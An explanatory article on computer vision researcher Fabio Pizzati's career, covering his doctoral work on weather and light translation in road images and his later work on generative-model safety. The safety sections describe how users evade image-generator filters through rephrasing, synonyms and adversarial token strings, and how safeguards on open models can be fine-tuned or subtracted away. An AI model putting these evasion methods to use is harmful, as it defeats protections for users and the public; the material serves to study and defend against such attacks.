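# Fabio Pizzati: career and research, from image translation at Inria to the safety of generative models

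## Who is Fabio Pizzati, and where has he studied and worked?

Fabio Pizzati is an Italian computer vision researcher who works on generative models, the AI systems that produce images and video. He is a research scientist and visiting lecturer at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. His early papers came out of research on self-driving cars and dealt with how to turn a photograph of a dry street into a believable photograph of the same street in the rain. Since 2024 he has also published on controlling video models and on the safety of generative models, including ways to stop image generators from producing harmful pictures. He wrote nearly all of these papers with several co-authors.

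MBZUAI's page *Fabio Pizzati* lists him as "Visiting Lecturer of Computer Vision and Research Scientist". The faculty list on its *Computer vision research* page also gives him the lecturer's title, not a professor's. The university welcomed him as one of 19 new faculty members in its *First OFEA Newsletter*, sent on 23 January 2026, although he had already worked there for more than a year as a postdoctoral researcher. Some other websites still list him as a postdoc.

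### Parma, Paris and Bologna

Pizzati earned a B.Sc. in computer, communications and electronics engineering and then an M.Sc. in computer engineering at the University of Parma in northern Italy. According to his website, he began his doctoral research on 1 October 2019, when he joined RITS in Paris, a team that worked on intelligent transportation systems at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. His supervisor was Raoul de Charette, now a research director at Inria, who describes his interest as robust and interpretable understanding of visual scenes.

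The team changed its name while Pizzati was in it. In July 2022, Inria and the car-parts company Valeo set up Astra, a joint team for research on automated and safe transport. Astra (2022) presented it as the direct successor of RITS. De Charette's computer vision group inside Astra is called Astra-Vision, so biographies that place the doctorate at RITS or at Astra-Vision refer to the same laboratory.

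The project began as a collaboration with an industrial partner, VisLab, the Italian computer vision laboratory of the chip company Ambarella. Its subject was domain adaptation (making a model trained on one kind of image work on another). The first paper of the doctorate, *Domain Bridge for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation and Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), by Pizzati, de Charette and colleagues, lists VisLab as his first affiliation and Inria as his second. *Physics-informed Guided Disentanglement in Generative Networks* (2021), by Pizzati, Cerri and de Charette, also lists both affiliations for him. Pietro Cerri of VisLab co-wrote four of the six papers from the doctoral years.

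Fabio Pizzati did his PhD in the University of Bologna's doctoral programme in "Automotive per una mobilità intelligente" (automotive engineering for intelligent mobility). Short biographies, including those on the MBZUAI and Creative Destruction Lab websites, tend to mention only Inria, a research institute whose doctoral students enrol at a university for the degree. Bologna's repository holds his thesis, *Exploring domain-informed and physics-guided learning in image-to-image translation* (2022). It lists him in the programme's 34th cycle, or intake of students, and dates his defence to 29 November 2022, as does his own website.

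How Bologna and Inria shared the doctorate is less clear. Bologna's record leaves the supervisor field blank and doesn't mention Inria. De Charette's *students* page lists Pizzati as a former PhD student without a co-supervisor, though it names co-supervisors for several others. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper lists Bologna as an affiliation. Most likely, de Charette directed the research in Paris while Bologna enrolled Pizzati and accepted his thesis. This evidence doesn't establish that the doctorate was a joint degree, which would require a formal agreement between the institutions.

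Pizzati's work gained recognition before he defended his thesis. In 2021 CVPR, the leading annual conference in computer vision, accepted one of his papers on image translation for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. In February 2022 VISAPP, a smaller vision conference, gave its best paper award to a study with Anthony Dell'Eva as first author and Pizzati as second. CVPR selected him for its doctoral consortium that May, and in October he spoke about using physics in image translation at Carnegie Mellon University's VASC seminar.

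### Oxford and Abu Dhabi

Pizzati started as a postdoc under Philip Torr in the Torr Vision Group at the University of Oxford on 1 March 2023, three months after the defence. He was there for about nineteen months by his own dates, or around two years according to MBZUAI's page. While at Oxford he was also a scientist in the artificial intelligence stream of the Paris branch of Creative Destruction Lab, a programme that advises young technology companies. In September 2023 he helped organise a workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine learning meeting, on training vision models when good labels are scarce.

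In April 2024 Pizzati spent a month at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia as the guest of Bernard Ghanem. The two had already worked together on a paper about training an image-and-text model entirely with synthetic data, released that February. It is the earliest of three 2024 papers on Pizzati's *Publications* list that Ghanem co-authored. In May 2024 Pizzati became a member of ELLIS, a pan-European network for research in machine learning and AI.

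He moved to MBZUAI in October 2024 as a postdoc with Ivan Laptev, a computer vision professor there, and wrote at the time that he was keeping "deep ties with Oxford". IMCC's page *Dr Fabio Pizzati*, on an Oxford University site, lists him as a key research collaborator of the group. He also arranged a month's visit to Inria in Paris for June 2025. MBZUAI promoted him to his present post in December 2025, and its computer vision department gave him its Rising Star award in February 2026.

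The six papers from 2020 to 2023 on Pizzati's publication list are all about image-to-image translation, which turns one kind of image into another while keeping the scene. The 2024 papers cover a much wider range of topics, namely image editing from written instructions, filters for harmful prompts, the merging of language models and the case for open-source AI. The underlying technology also changed from GANs to diffusion models.

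### Image domains and GANs

In this field, a domain is a set of images that share a condition, such as daytime, fog or a particular camera. Researchers usually treat it as a probability distribution over images, where some images are common and others almost never occur. Each photograph in a collection is then one sample from that distribution.

Much of the difficulty arises because weather and other conditions appear together in images. In the 2019 paper, Pizzati and colleagues wrote a domain as $K = \{K_W, K_O\}$, where $K_W$ covers the weather and its effects, such as falling rain or a wet road, and $K_O$ covers everything else, such as the city and the illumination. A collection of photographs shows the two only in combination. Their clear-weather images came from Cityscapes, a German dataset, and their rainy ones from Berkeley DeepDrive, an American dataset. A network that learns to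 turn the first into the second may add American streets along with the rain, because nothing in the data indicates that only the weather should change. The label "rainy" is also loose, since in the American dataset it can apply to a picture taken just after a shower, with no drops on the windshield.

A vision model often does worse on images from a domain that was missing from its training. Labelling new images for each condition is slow. For the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, annotators had to assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. Domain adaptation means trying to make a model work in a new domain where few or no such labels exist. One way is to translate the labelled clear-weather images into rainy ones and reuse the labels, since the cars and pedestrians stay in the same place.

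The network has to learn this translation from two separate sets of photographs, one of dry streets and one of wet streets. Pairs showing the same street dry and wet would be the obvious training data, but nobody can collect them on a real road because the traffic has moved on by the time the rain starts.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can learn from such piles. It consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, $G$, takes in a clear image $x$ and outputs an altered image $G(x)$. The discriminator, $D$, takes in an image and outputs a score for how real it looks. In the version that Pizzati and colleagues used in 2021, the discriminator should give 1 to a real rainy image $y$ and 0 to a generated one, and training penalises the squared distance from those targets:

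$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(D(y)-1)^2\big]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[(D(G(x))-1)^2\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the images. The first line is the discriminator's penalty and the second is the generator's. Minimizing the two penalties pushes $D(G(x))$ in opposite directions.

Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image of a street a score of 0.2. The discriminator's penalty for that image is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, while the generator's is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. If a later version of the image scores 0.7, the generator's penalty drops to 0.09 and the discriminator's rises to 0.49, so the discriminator now has more to correct. Training alternates between the two networks for many thousands of steps. Ideally, it ends with generated images that the discriminator cannot tell from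 real ones.

This score measures only realism. A generator could get a perfect score with a convincing rainy street that had nothing to do with the input, so methods for unpaired images add a further constraint. CycleGAN, a well-known example, trains a second generator to translate the rainy image back to a clear one and penalises any difference between the result and the original. MUNIT, the system on which Pizzati and colleagues built their 2019 method, separates an image's content, roughly the layout of the scene, from its style, roughly its look, so one street can receive many styles of rain. Even with these constraints, GANs are notoriously unstable to train, and they need sets of images that represent both domains well.

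### Diffusion models, prompts and text encoders

A diffusion model has no discriminator. It learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an ordinary image $x_0$ and mixes in a known amount of random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mixture of picture and noise. When it is close to 1, the picture is slightly grainy, and when it is close to 0, almost nothing remains but static. The network is trained to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ from the noisy picture $x_t$ and the noise level $t$, with a penalty on the squared error. Because this target is fixed, training is steadier than for a GAN, whose generator has a moving target.

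To produce a new image, the program starts from pure static. The network predicts the noise in it, the program removes some of that noise, and the result goes back into the network. After dozens of rounds, a picture is left. The early rounds mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in texture and fine detail. Different starting static gives a different picture. To save computation, many models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size at the end. Video models apply the same procedure to a whole block of frames at once.

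So far nothing determines what the picture will show. A text-to-image model adds a written prompt as a further input at every round. Its training images come with captions, and a caption helps with the denoising task: a blurred red shape is easier to clean up when the caption mentions a bus. The network therefore learns to predict noise differently for different texts. At generation time most systems strengthen this effect by making two predictions in each round, $\varepsilon_c$ with the prompt and $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ without it, and exaggerating the difference between them:

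$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

When the weight $w$ is 1, this is the prediction for the prompt. Larger values make the picture match the text more closely, but usually reduce variety.

Because the image network cannot process words directly, a text encoder first splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Layers of computation then adjust each embedding based on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Several widely used generators use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that an image and a fitting description get similar numbers.

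The image network receives only the prompt's embeddings, so two prompts with few words in common can produce much the same picture if their embeddings are close. A filter that checks for forbidden words will miss such a rephrasing. Latent Guard, a prompt filter that Pizzati worked on at Oxford, checks for harmful content in the embeddings, which still carry the prompt's meaning.

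## How did his doctoral research change the weather and light in road images?

Self-driving cars have to drive at night and in bad weather, but most labelled road images show clear days. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick report in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) that half of traffic deaths happen at night and 14% in rain, and that recording and labelling such conditions is costly and unsafe.

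The shortage matters for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category, as the Cityscapes annotators did by hand. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators assigned to a category, divided by the number that either assigned to it, averaged over all categories. In *ManiFest* (Pizzati, Lalonde and de Charette, 2021), a network trained on daytime streets scored 12.93% on night images, and the same network scored 49.23% after training on real night images.

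Translated images could fill the gap, but the GANs of the time produced poor ones. In 2019 Pizzati and colleagues tried CycleGAN and MUNIT on their images of clear German streets and rainy American ones. CycleGAN only shifted the colours, while MUNIT's output collapsed into unusable pictures. Neither added convincing drops on the windshield or reflections on the road. The team blamed the large differences between the two datasets and the fact that drops change an image much less than a wet road does, even though a few drops make a scene look much rainier.

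Image translation networks need large datasets and a good grasp of context. Pizzati's thesis proposes using human knowledge to make up for some of what they lack. The first part uses what people know about image domains, such as which features two conditions share, and the second uses simple physics.

### Using knowledge about domains

Domain Bridge, the 2019 method, reduces the differences between the two image sets that are unrelated to weather. Pizzati and his colleagues sampled 39,934 frames from five driving videos on a single YouTube channel, two in clear weather and three in rain. They added the clear frames to the German set and the rainy frames to the American set. All five videos had the same camera setup, so the new frames differ mainly in weather. The enlarged sets therefore have more in common, and rain accounts for more of the remaining difference. A MUNIT network trained on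 these sets did produce drops and reflections.

The authors then adapted a segmentation network to rain. It first trained on clear Cityscapes images, and then on a mixture of those images and their rainy translations, with the original labels for both. Each time a translated image came up, the program drew a new style of rain for it, so the same street could appear once with light rain and once with heavy rain. The last step used real rainy images, which had no labels. Here the network's own confident predictions served as labels, with a weight for each pixel $u$:

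$$w_u = \frac{p_u-\alpha}{1-\alpha} \quad \text{if } p_u \geq \alpha, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $p_u$ is the network's confidence in its top prediction, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that starts at 0.8. At that value, a pixel with 90% confidence gets half weight and one with 75% gets none. Earlier methods usually had to store predictions for the whole dataset to set such thresholds. This method instead adjusts $\alpha$ during training, along with the network, and a balancing term, $\log^2(1-\alpha)$, keeps it from rising to 1, where every pixel would get zero weight.

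The authors compared their results on real rainy images with those of AdaptSegNet and BDL, two recent domain adaptation methods.

| Training | mIoU in rain |
|---|---|
| Clear images only | 31.67% |
| AdaptSegNet | 33.44% |
| BDL | 39.60% |
| Domain Bridge, one rain style per image | 35.18% |
| Domain Bridge, many rain styles | 39.72% |
| Domain Bridge, many rain styles and weighted predictions | 40.04% |

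The lead over BDL is only 0.44 points, and the authors describe the two methods as on par, with theirs being simpler. Most of the gain seems to come from the variety of rain styles, not from the bridge. CycleGAN's unconvincing images led to a score of 35.09%, almost the same as the bridged images with a single rain style.

The standard measures of image quality were even less helpful. The Inception Score, for example, is high when a classifier can sort the generated images confidently and the images are spread across its categories. MUNIT's collapsed output scored 1.92 and the bridged images 1.69. Yet training on the MUNIT output lowered the segmentation score to 20.78%, far below the score without translation. The segmentation results in Pizzati's doctoral papers are therefore better evidence than the image-quality scores.

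In *Leveraging Local Domains for Image-to-Image Translation*, Dell'Eva, Pizzati and colleagues (2021) used knowledge about where things are in an image. A GAN that translates neat highways into rougher roads tends to change the sky and ignore the lane markings, even though lane detectors have to deal with missing paint. They cut small patches from just 15 highway images, some around lane markings and others from bare asphalt, and trained a GAN to turn the first kind into the second. Another network blended the two to imitate partly worn paint. The final test used 110 Indian scenes with worn or missing markings, and none of the training images came from those roads. One lane detector's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.0% on these scenes and barely changed on the original highways. They also made snowy roads out of images with snow only on the sidewalk, and one segmentation network's score for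 sidewalks rose from 39.52% to 49.52%. But when every training image had added snow, that network's score for roads fell from 74.95% to 36.43%.

ManiFest needs images of the target condition, but 25 are enough. Pizzati and colleagues filled in the missing information from a related condition that has plenty of images. For night, they used 3,090 synthetic night scenes, which look artificial but show which parts of a picture change together, such as the whole sky darkening at once. The network finds the mixture of real day and synthetic night that best fits the 25 real night photographs, then adds a learned correction for whatever the mixture lacks. The team measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a vision network extracts from them, with lower scores being better. ManiFest scored 81.01, while MUNIT scored 91.61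 with the same 25 photographs and 79.20 with 400. Training on ManiFest's translations raised the night segmentation score from 12.93% to 24.31%, a little under a third of the way to the score from training on real night images. ManiFest also produced plausible pictures of erupting volcanoes, which are dangerous to photograph, from four examples.

### Letting physics draw the raindrops

Rainy photographs often have drops on the lens or windshield, and a GAN learns to imitate the drops along with the wet street. Pizzati, Cerri and de Charette (2020), in *Model-based occlusion disentanglement for image-to-image translation*, found that the GAN imitates the drops poorly, as whitish blurs that are often in fixed positions. It does this because a blur is an easy way to get a better score from the discriminator. On one test image, all five networks they compared put drops on the same tree.

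Researchers already had good physical models of a raindrop on glass. The authors let such a model draw the drops during training and left the rest of the scene to the GAN. The discriminator receives the combined picture

$$y = \alpha\,G(x) + (1-\alpha)\,O(G(x), w, z)$$

where $G(x)$ is the generator's rainy street and $O$ is the same street seen through rendered drops. For each pixel, $\alpha$ is the share that comes from the street without drops. The symbol $w$ stands for physical properties, here the blur of the drops, and $z$ for random ones such as their positions. Since the picture already has drops, the generator gains little by painting more, and can only improve its score by making the street itself look wet. After training, a user can leave the drops out or add a different kind, such as the sharp drops typical of dashcam videos.

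This works only if the rendered drops resemble real ones, and nobody had measured the blur in the training images. Pizzati and his co-authors estimated it with the discriminator from an ordinary clear-to-rain GAN. They froze the discriminator, drew drops on clear images, and adjusted the blur until the discriminator's score for these images was as close as possible to its score for real rain. In a test with artificial drops of known blur, the estimate was off by 1.02% on average.

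They drew the drops mainly on regions such as trees and buildings, which look much the same wet or dry, because GANs tend to put drops there. When they drew drops everywhere, the generator stopped adding its own, but it also stopped producing the reflections on the road.

On nuScenes, a driving dataset from the United States and Singapore, the method had an Inception Score of 1.53, against 1.21 for MUNIT, on which it builds. Pizzati and his co-authors also added rain to Cityscapes images and used them to fine-tune a segmentation network. The network's average precision on real rainy images rose from 18.7% to 27.7%. Fine-tuning on rain from physics-based rendering alone gave 25.6%, but the test set had only 25 labelled images, so the 2.1-point difference could be due to chance.

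*Publications* lists an extended version in the 2023 volume of the journal T-PAMI. In it, Pizzati and colleagues added fog and estimated properties that can't be adjusted smoothly, such as the number and shape of drops. They used a genetic algorithm, which tries a group of settings, keeps the best and varies them. The algorithm saved days of manual tuning but lowered the Inception Score from 1.53 to 1.25. They also showed that a second neural network can draw the dirt on a lens when there is no usable physical model, though the user then loses control over how the dirt looks. The 56 people surveyed rated the method's rainy scenes wetter than MUNIT's.

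### CoMoGAN and the daily cycle

All these methods essentially change an image from one condition to another, while real light changes gradually. In *CoMoGAN*, Pizzati, Cerri and de Charette (2021) built a network that can also produce any condition in between. It takes an image and a number $\phi$ that specifies the condition. For fog, $\phi$ runs along a line from 0 for clear air to 1 for a visibility of about 70 metres. For the time of day, it runs around a circle from 0 to $2\pi$, because the cycle of day, dusk, night and dawn repeats. Positions on the circle correspond to the height of the sun, from 30° above the horizon to 40° below it.

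Earlier methods for changing images gradually needed labelled images of the stages in between, such as a separate set for dusk. CoMoGAN needs only a set of daytime images and an unsorted set from the rest of the day-night cycle.

The position enters through a layer that the authors call Functional Instance Normalization (FIN). Inside the network, an image is a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. An ordinary instance normalization layer subtracts a map's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The scale and the shift carry much of the image's style. In FIN, both depend on $\phi$:

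$$\mathrm{FIN}(x,\phi) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,f_\gamma(\phi) + f_\beta(\phi)$$

On a line, the two functions have the form $a\phi + b$. On the circle they are

$$f_\gamma(\phi) = a_\gamma\cos\phi + b_\gamma, \qquad f_\beta(\phi) = a_\beta\sin\phi + b_\beta$$

and training sets the values of $a$ and $b$.

Suppose one number in the feature maps of a daytime street image equals 1 after the subtraction and division, and training has arrived at $a_\gamma = 0.4$, $b_\gamma = 1$, $a_\beta = 0.5$ and $b_\beta = 0$ (made-up values). The number changes around the circle as follows.

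| Position $\phi$ | Time of day | Scale | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | day | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| $\pi/2$ | dusk | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| $\pi$ | night | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $3\pi/2$ | dawn | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2\pi$ | day | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Dusk and dawn have the same scale but opposite shifts, so the network can give them different colours. Many such scales and shifts change together, and the later layers turn them into a picture.

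The layer alone doesn't tie $\pi$ to night. That link comes from a rough physical model $M$, which needs no training:

$$M(x,\phi) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\Omega\big(x,\ \mathrm{HSK}(\phi)+\mathrm{corr}(\phi)\big) + \mathrm{corr}(\phi)$$

Here $\Omega$ is a simple method for making a daytime picture look like night, and HSK is a model of how bright the sky is at a given height of the sun. The correction adds a tint, reddish at dusk and purplish at dawn, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the darkened version. At $\phi = \pi$, the model turns the example street into a dark copy with faded colours. It only changes existing pixels, so the street lamps stay off.

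A network that copied $M$ would never show the lamps lit. CoMoGAN therefore produces two pictures for each position during training. One must match $M$ pixel by pixel, while the other goes to the discriminator, which compares it with real photographs. The two pictures share the features that pass through FIN, and each also has its own. The shared features can capture what changes with the sun, such as darkness and tint, and the second picture's own features can add lights.

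Another network, $\phi$-Net, estimates how far apart two images are on the circle. Training penalizes the generator if $\phi$-Net places the realistic picture for $\pi$ near $M$'s picture for dusk. A last penalty applies if the output at $\phi = 0$ differs from the original photograph.

In the finished sequence, the sun sinks until it shines into the camera, the street goes dark and surfaces reflect the light. The picture then barely changes through the night and brightens again at dawn. $M$ does not include the sun's glare, the reflections or the steady night, so the network must have learned them from the photographs.

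For this task, CoMoGAN used the Waymo Open Dataset, with 105,307 daytime training images and 27,272 from dusk, dawn and night. A separate network, trained to estimate the sun's height from real photographs, checked the generated images. CoMoGAN's average error was 9.84°, compared with 13.80° for the best rival and 21.12° for $M$ alone. The rivals had the added advantage of labels for dusk and dawn. The network's error on real photographs was only 3.61°, so CoMoGAN's timing was still far from exact. CoMoGAN's Inception Score was 1.59, against MUNIT's 1.43. A version with FIN on a line instead of a circle scored 1.65, but it could no longer distinguish dusk from dawn.

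To test whether the images would help a driving system, Pizzati and his co-authors used CoMoGAN to translate synthetic street scenes into realistic ones with varying amounts of fog, then trained a segmentation network on the results. The network scored 43.0% on real clear images, against 38.3% with MUNIT's translations and 10.9% with no translation. The gain was smaller in real fog, where the network scored 23.4% with CoMoGAN, 21.8% with MUNIT, and 21.5% with a plain physical fog model.

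The method has limits, which the authors acknowledge. It needs a physical model of the change, which doesn't exist for some tasks, such as turning one face into another. It also needs examples from the whole cycle, and training without dusk and dawn images failed badly.

Many newer systems build on diffusion models or close relatives of them. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a large pretrained video model to change the weather in whole driving videos, including the spray from tyres. They still had no real pairs of the same scene in two kinds of weather, so they had to generate one half of each pair. GANs are also still in use. Shapiro and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion adds nonexistent things to scenes of dense traffic, and they got their best object-detection results by combining a driving simulator with a GAN, without diffusion.

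## How did his work at Oxford turn to the safety of generative models?

During his doctorate, Pizzati tried to make generated images more realistic. By the time he reached Oxford, image generators were realistic enough to cause harm, and in 2024 he co-wrote three papers on AI safety: one on a filter for harmful image prompts, one in favour of releasing AI models openly, and one on how merging a language model with another model affects its safety training. His other Oxford papers include SynthCLIP, a CLIP model trained only on generated images and captions, and a study of how the variety of training images affects vision models.

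### Latent Guard

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, blocks prompts that contain blacklisted words. This takes little computation, but users can get around it by rephrasing. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also screens prompts with a language model, which takes far more computation. Other systems check the image after they have already done the computation to generate it.

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) kept the idea of a blacklist but applied it to the meaning of a prompt. Pizzati was the last of the six authors. Their filter checks whether a prompt contains any concept from a list, such as "murder", rather than whether it is "unsafe" in general. The operator can change the list without retraining the filter, for example to add a new president's name after an election.

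Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, generated the training data. It wrote short image captions around each harmful concept, much as in SynthCLIP, then rewrote each caption to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". Since these two captions differ only in the verb, the filter has to learn to use the verb to tell them apart.

The filter is a small layer on top of the generator's own text encoder, in this case CLIP's, which stays unchanged. The layer takes the encoder's embeddings of the concept and the prompt and applies cross-attention, which weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept:

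$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h = A\,V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the concept, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors, 128 in the final version. For the concept "murder", the token "murdered" should get most of the weight and "a", "man" and "gets" almost none. The layer makes 16 of these comparisons in parallel and combines the results into one embedding, $h_p$, which represents the prompt in relation to that concept. The concept also has its own embedding, $h_c$.

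Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls matching embeddings together and pushes others apart. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(h_c,h_u)/T}}{e^{s(h_c,h_u)/T}+\sum_n e^{s(h_c,h_n)/T}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $T$ is a constant and $h_u$ belongs to the harmful prompt. The sum covers the prompts that should end up far away, namely the safe rewrite, the other safe prompts in the batch and the harmful prompts about other concepts. Suppose $T$ is 0.1, the murder prompt has a similarity of 0.6 to "murder", and the kiss prompt, the only one in the sum, has 0.5 (made-up values). The loss is then 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.007.

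The filter compares the prompt with every concept on the list and blocks the prompt if the cosine distance between $h_c$ and $h_p$ is below a threshold $\gamma$ for any concept. This distance is small when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about 1 millisecond, while generating an image takes seconds.

### How well the filter works

The authors' dataset, CoPro, has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. They trained the filter on 578 concepts and kept 145 for testing. Some test prompts name the concept and others use a synonym. In the adversarial prompts, a search algorithm replaced the concept with a string of 20 tokens that CLIP encodes in nearly the same way. The table shows the share of prompts that three of the methods sorted correctly into safe and unsafe.

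| Test prompts | Word blacklist | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training concepts, explicit | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Training concepts, synonyms | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| New concepts, explicit | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| New concepts, synonyms | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| New concepts, adversarial | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

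The plain word list did well when the prompt named the concept outright, and it beat Latent Guard on new concepts. On synonyms and adversarial prompts, it was not much better than guessing. The language model did best on adversarial prompts but took 0.383 seconds per prompt. It was small, with 7 billion parameters, so a current one might well beat Latent Guard on synonyms too.

Unlike accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the filter rates a random harmful prompt as riskier than a random safe one, so pure guessing scores 0.5. For the training concepts, Latent Guard reached 0.985 on explicit prompts and 0.914 on synonyms. When the authors left the safe prompts out of training, the score for synonyms fell to 0.607. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the synonym score only from 0.914 to 0.908, although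 it lowered the score for adversarial prompts from 0.908 to 0.818. The safe prompts therefore seem to matter more than the design of the layer.

Liu and his co-authors also tested Latent Guard on two outside datasets, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P. I2P contains only prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, so they added harmless captions from another dataset. Latent Guard's accuracy was 0.794 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 on the extended I2P, compared with 0.752 and 0.650 for the language model. A classifier trained on the same data to label prompts directly as safe or unsafe scored 0.737 and 0.654, which supports the decision to look for concepts instead. However, they retuned the threshold for each outside dataset in every method that used one, and an operator facing unfamiliar prompts may have no labelled examples to do this with.

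A later audit, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), suggests that this matters. It tested Latent Guard at its default threshold on a different set of prompts. In standard American English, the filter flagged only 37.27% of the harmful prompts, along with 3.79% of the harmless ones. The threshold may partly explain the misses, as may kinds of harm that the concept list doesn't cover. When the same prompts were put into African American Vernacular English, the filter flagged 52.39% of the harmful ones and 8.08% of the harmless ones. The meaning had not changed, so the filter still reacts to wording to some extent.

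Another measure is the inappropriate probability (IP), the share of images from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers mark as unsafe. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on I2P, Latent Guard lowered the IP from 0.365 to 0.066. Other researchers' model with explicit content removed, an approach Pizzati later took up at MBZUAI, scored 0.312. The comparison favours Latent Guard because each blocked prompt counts as a safe blank image, so a filter that blocked everything would score zero. The IP also takes no account of harmless prompts that get blocked.

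I2P has also become an easier test. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a safety system from Alibaba, tried I2P's pornographic prompts on five recent open models, and only about 3% to 16% of the resulting images were pornographic. Researchers still use I2P, for example in *SP-Guard* (2025), but a low IP on it is weaker evidence that a safety method works on these newer models than it was on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Like Latent Guard, the InGuard system checks prompts in the generator's own embeddings. It grades each prompt as benign, risky or unsafe, and tries to generate safe pictures from the risky ones instead of refusing them.

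Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter depends heavily on its list of concepts. With half of them missing, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 0.794 to 0.600. They also note that captions written by a language model may differ from what real users type, and that each new text encoder needs its own training run, though one run takes only about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. They published the trained weights, which attackers can study to find prompts that get through. They advise operators to generate their own training data and to use several defences in sequence: a quick word list, then Latent Guard, then a generator that steers away from harmful content, and finally a check of the finished image.

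### The case for open models

Latent Guard depended on models that other people had released. It needed direct access to a generator's text encoder, and an open language model wrote its data. In the same year, Pizzati was one of 24 authors of a position paper in favour of such releases, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). They argued that developers should be allowed and encouraged to open-source their models responsibly, where it makes economic sense for them. They opposed forcing companies to do so. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

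Their argument covers only the near and middle term, when people adopt and scale up existing technology. They leave out the long term, which they define as starting with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

A company can call a model "open" after publishing its weights and keeping everything else secret. The authors therefore divided language models into components, such as training code, training data, safety tests and weights, and rated each from 1 (closed) to 5 (free of restrictions). A licence gets one point for each of five permissions: research use, commercial use, free modification, copyright over derived work, and the right to release that work under another licence. The licence for Meta's Llama 2, which covered the weights and the code for running the model, got three points. Meta did not release the training code or data.

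They applied this scale to 40 language models from 2019 to 2023. The weights and the code to run them were open about as often as closed, but training data and safety tests were mostly closed. So outsiders could use many of these models but couldn't check how the developers had tested them.

Much of the paper describes the benefits of openness. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which they can't do through a company's online service. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their needs. Businesses keep control of their data, and no provider can withdraw the model they depend on.

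Eiras and colleagues concede that anyone can fine-tune an open model to produce harmful content, and that some people already publish "uncensored" versions that follow any instruction. A developer also can't recall or repair a model once others have downloaded it. They cite several studies that found closed models generally safer. But they reply that closed models have similar weaknesses. Users trick them into breaking their rules, customers can fine-tune away their safeguards, and the weights sometimes leak. They add that criminals can build their own models, and that someone who wants to make a weapon still has to get the materials. Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. Pizzati and his co-authors used one as the language model in the Latent Guard tests, and another to write harmful questions in the merging study.

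The hardest objection to answer is that an open release is irreversible and its safeguards can be removed. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open-source these models, at least at first. Closed models have weaknesses too, but this only partly answers the objection, because a company can fix a closed model or cut off a user, while copies of an open one stay in circulation. For the models of the time, the authors could reply that the likely harms were limited to problems such as scams, toxic text and bad advice. That reply gets weaker as models improve, and the authors asked for a new assessment if their assumptions stopped holding.

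By late 2026, the best open models are only months behind the strongest closed ones, and both are far more capable than the 40 models surveyed in the 2024 paper. That paper therefore offers limited help in deciding whether to release the most powerful models today. Safeguards also remain easy to remove. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how someone can undo a model's safety training by simple subtraction on its weights.

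The position paper doesn't necessarily represent Pizzati's own views, since a disclaimer states that the authors don't all agree with every point. Meta, which releases open models itself, paid for travel and organised the workshop where the project began, but had no editorial input. The paper is the only item on AI policy in the news list on Pizzati's website. The talks he lists there with a subject date from 2020 to 2022 and were all about image translation.

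### Merging language models

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. It is popular because it costs little and needs no access to the original training data. A common method starts from a base model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and adds part of what makes each expert model different:

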